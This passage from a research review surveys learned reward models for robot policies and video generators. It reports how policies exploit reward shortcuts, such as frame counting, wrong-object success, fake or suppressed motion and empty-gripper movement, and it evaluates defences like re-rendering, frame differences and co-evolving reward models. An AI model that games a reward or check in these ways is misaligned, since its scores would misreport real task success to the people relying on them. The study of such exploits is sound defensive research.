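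Neither method forces a model to use frame order. A clipped video differs from the full one in its last frame, and a relabelled video differs in its instruction, so a model can grade either kind of video using only the last frame and the text. Policies trained on RoboReward's grades improved on a real robot, but Lee and colleagues compared the mixtures only on fixed videos. Relabelling also did not stop RoboReward-8B from reinforcing the wrong-drawer behaviour. Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives, which are failed examples that closely resemble success. Here, these would show the same action on another object in the scene.

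Rewinding does alter the sequence. The altered demonstrations that ReWiND learns from include rewound ones, in which the robot appears to undo its work. *Position*, whose researchers retrained ReWiND on a large set of demonstrations, gives the loss as

Σ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²],

where rₜ is the score at frame t of a demonstration with T frames, and rₜ⁻ is the score at the same frame of an altered copy. The first term makes the score rise steadily through a demonstration, and the second pushes it towards zero in the altered copy. A model that only counts frames fits the first term perfectly and fails on the second. To fit both, the model has to notice the alteration, but it might do so from an unnatural movement without learning what the task requires. *Position* also contains the objection that altered successes do not resemble the failures that policies produce.

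Real failures avoid this problem, and the same researchers put examples of them in GVL's prompt without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly changed how often GVL's rankings of rollouts matched people's. Adding videos of the failures to the descriptions improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, but did not help with harder tasks. When the prompt also included a score for every frame of the failed rollout, accuracy improved by about 10% even for pouring and using tools.

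GVL produced those frame scores, so nobody labelled them by hand. It generated ten sets for a pair of rollouts, and the researchers kept a set that ranked the pair the same way a person had. The written descriptions came from evaluators' feedback on the tasks in the test, so the gains may be smaller for a task without recorded failures. The researchers tested the method only on fixed videos.

### Changing the input

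Li, Gao and colleagues had found that their base reward model's features barely separated original edits from hold-2 copies. They therefore gave the model a second input, the change in each pixel from one frame to the next:

Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ).

The tanh function leaves small differences almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. The frames of a hold-2 copy run x₁, x₁, x₃, x₃ and so on, so every other difference is zero, and in a frozen clip every difference is zero. Playing a clip backwards changes the sign of the differences and reverses their order, so this input also contains the direction of change.

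The training loss has three parts. The first is a Bradley–Terry loss that teaches the model to prefer an original edit to its held and frozen copies. The second, also a Bradley–Terry loss, teaches it to prefer the original to fake motion, which the researchers made by randomly shifting each frame by up to 6 pixels and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. The result changes constantly but contains no coherent added movement. The third is a quality anchor, which keeps the model's scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of the base model. The table shows the results of removing each part in turn.

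| Model | Prefers original to hold-2 | Prefers original to fake motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No quality anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

On the VE-Bench motion ladder, the complete model never gave a suppressed copy the highest score. Because frame differences of exactly zero are an easy clue, a harder test used clips slowed to a fifth of their speed, in which every frame blended two neighbouring frames of the original. The model still preferred the original 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the composite reward.

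The new reward also preserved motion when Li, Gao and colleagues used it for training. Motion rose by 1% on the six UniVideo clips that moved at the start and by 9% on eight CogVideoX-2b clips. On UniVideo, the match between frames and text did not improve under the new reward, but it rose by 0.05 under the composite reward that removed the motion. The new reward may therefore have preserved motion partly by changing the clips less. On CogVideoX-2b, the match with the text improved equally under both rewards.

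DiTaR computes the reward from a new representation, which Li, Wang and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, an encoder compresses a five-frame clip into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the later part of the clip from this code, the start of the clip and the instruction. Since the instruction already identifies the task, the code mainly needs to hold other visual details. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and decoder and replace the decoder's instruction with a second code, computed from the video. This second code has to provide the information that the instruction provided, so it should contain the changes that matter to the task.

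Another model learns how the second code normally develops, and the reward is exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋₄), where e is that model's error. When these rewards are summed over an episode, most terms cancel, leaving the last four values of exp(−e) minus the first four. Without discounting, a policy therefore cannot collect unlimited reward by repeating the same movements.

The researchers added this reward to the simulator's success signal and an exploration bonus. They compared it with other learned rewards on 12 MetaWorld and 4 ManiSkill tasks. For real robots, they labeled 150 recorded demonstrations with each reward and trained policies on them. The table gives final success rates.

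| Learned reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Even though they still received the true success signal, policies trained with VIPER or Diffusion Reward performed worse than policies trained without a learned reward. ReWiND improved performance on one benchmark and reduced it on the other. Replacing DiTaR's two-stage representation with an ordinary compressed one lowered success on MetaWorld to 67.2%, so the two-stage representation accounts for much of the gain.

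The separation is incomplete, though, because moving the camera in MetaWorld videos changed DiTaR's reward by 24.3%, about as much as shuffling nearby frames did (22.2%). The policy results also provide little evidence about resistance to exploitation. In simulation, the success signal counteracts a misleading reward. On the real robot, each success rate comes from 30 trials, and the policies learned from fixed recordings, so they could not search for new behaviour that the reward scored too highly.

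A simpler approach is to compare two frames at a time. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a model to predict how far apart two frames are in a successful demonstration. For frames u and v out of T, the target is

d = (v − u)/(T − 1).

The model is trained to predict the signed distance between two frames. For frames 3 and 5 of a nine-frame video, the target is 0.25, or −0.25 in the opposite order. The model receives no frame numbers, so it cannot fit these targets by counting. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward at each step is the predicted distance between the current frame and the next, plus a signal for true success. Closing a drawer gives a positive reward and opening it again gives a negative one, while hovering should give almost none.

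A reward model that takes a pair of frames as input can still rely on static cues. It can estimate each frame's position in a demonstration from appearance alone, then subtract one position from the other. If g(x) is the position it assigns to frame x, the reward from x₁ to x₂ is g(x₂) − g(x₁), which is the change in a single-frame progress score.

A reward model that scores single frames cannot distinguish two moments that look alike. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches to open a drawer and later withdraws after placing an object. The two views look alike, but the first is four steps from the end and the second is one step away, so the model predicts the average, 2.5 steps, for both. The researchers suggest giving the model several recent frames instead of one, which would let it distinguish reaching from withdrawing.

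With 100 demonstrations for each of ten MetaWorld tasks, their method trained policies that achieved nearly perfect success on nine tasks within 200,000 interactions per task. It also outperformed the benchmark's hand-written rewards in final success and learning speed. A measure based on steady progress suits these tasks better than it would suit tasks with repeated views.

### Re-rendering what the reward model sees

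The wrong-drawer failures need a different repair, because the robot's mistake was visible in the final frame. Luo and colleagues left Robometer unchanged and altered the frames it scored:

1. After a rollout, restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames.
2. Return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position.
3. Render the frames again and score them with the same instruction.

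If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show the arm moving but both drawers staying where they started. On the initial policy's rollouts, the average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from .61 to .19, while the average for successes hardly changed (.64 to .61).

The next table counts outcomes in 512 drawer rollouts and 128 stacking rollouts. The stacking results are for the placement in which Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%. For results from three training runs, the table gives the range.

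| Reward used in training | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object | Stacking: success | Stacking: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88 | 72 | 24 | 26 |
| Re-rendered, with reset | 159–162 | 72–92 | 102–106 | 0 |
| Re-rendered, without reset | 145 | 133 | 1–29 | 47–91 |
| Zero if another object moved | 25 | 29 | | |

In the control, which rendered the unchanged scene a second time without the reset, the policies still learned to use the wrong object, so the reset, rather than the second rendering, prevented this error. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It failed because the initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

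Policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward kept the benefit on the physical robot. They opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

The method needs a simulator that records the state of every object and can render the scene again. A developer who trains directly on a real robot cannot put the upper drawer back in recorded footage. The instruction must also make clear which objects the robot should move, and this is harder for "tidy the kitchen" than for "open the middle drawer".

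### New cues and new exploits

A reward that responds to a new cue gives the policy a new way to raise its score. Motion was such a cue in the editing experiments. When trained without fake-motion examples, the model that received frame differences was no better than chance at preferring a real edit to a randomly jittered one, because it had learned to detect movement but not which movement was right.

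The added examples fixed this for jitter, but a generator could produce other kinds of false movement. Li, Gao and colleagues created another kind by applying the motion from one video to the first frame of another. People chose the original in every vote. The complete model agreed with them on 77% of pairs, compared with at most 63% for the other rewards, but an optimizer might find the remaining errors. The fine-tuning experiments measured how much the clips moved, so they could not show whether the movement was appropriate.

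Training a reward model to put frames in order encourages it to track elapsed time. Robometer's training data includes partly reversed clips and mismatched instructions, yet its scores still rose through most of a video when the instruction named the wrong object. Liu and colleagues make the shortcut harder by withholding frame numbers, but a model can still infer elapsed time from other visible changes. In successful demonstrations, the position of the robot's arm often tracks progress closely, so a policy could earn much of the progress reward by moving an empty gripper along the usual path. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the signal for true success limits the benefit of doing so.

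The re-rendered reward misses side effects because the reset erases the evidence of them. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the new frames show the glass upright. The drawer policies showed no sign of exploiting this. The share of rollouts in which they opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 percentage points after training, about the same increase as under the ground-truth reward (5.0 points), which also doesn't penalize opening that drawer.

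Designers cannot foresee every exploit, so another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. Su and colleagues do this for video generators with CORE. In each round, they update the reward model about ten times on the generator's latest clips and on real videos, then update the generator once. For a given prompt, the reward model's loss is

log(1 + exp(s_gen − s_good)) + 0.5 · log(1 + exp(s_poor − s_good)),

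where s_gen is its score for a generated clip, s_good for a good real video and s_poor for a poor one, such as a video with little or unstable movement. The first term lowers the scores of generated clips relative to good real videos, so a new exploit should lose its advantage in the next round. With that term alone, the reward model could simply learn to tell real videos from generated ones. The second term makes it judge quality among real videos too.

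CORE restrains the generator in two other ways. The generator gains nothing from this reward once its clip scores as highly as the matching real video. Additional losses, called anchors, keep its features and predictions close to real data. The table compares CORE with runs that updated the reward model but lacked the score limit and the feature anchor.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
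|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Updated reward only, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| Updated reward only, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| CORE, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

Updating the reward model alone did not prevent motion collapse. CORE avoided it and raised the overall VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92, but imaging quality ended below its starting level. In the ablation study, the average of six measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1 entirely because of dynamic degree, while the average of the other five fell slightly. The run without the extra restraints also showed no obvious problem at step 300, so CORE's result at step 600 does not rule out a later decline.

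The first term of the loss also treats every generated clip as worse than the good real video, even after the generator has become good. VICE, the earlier robotics method that labels every state the policy visits as a failure, has a similar problem. As a robot learns to close the drawer, more of the examples labelled as failures show the drawer closed correctly.
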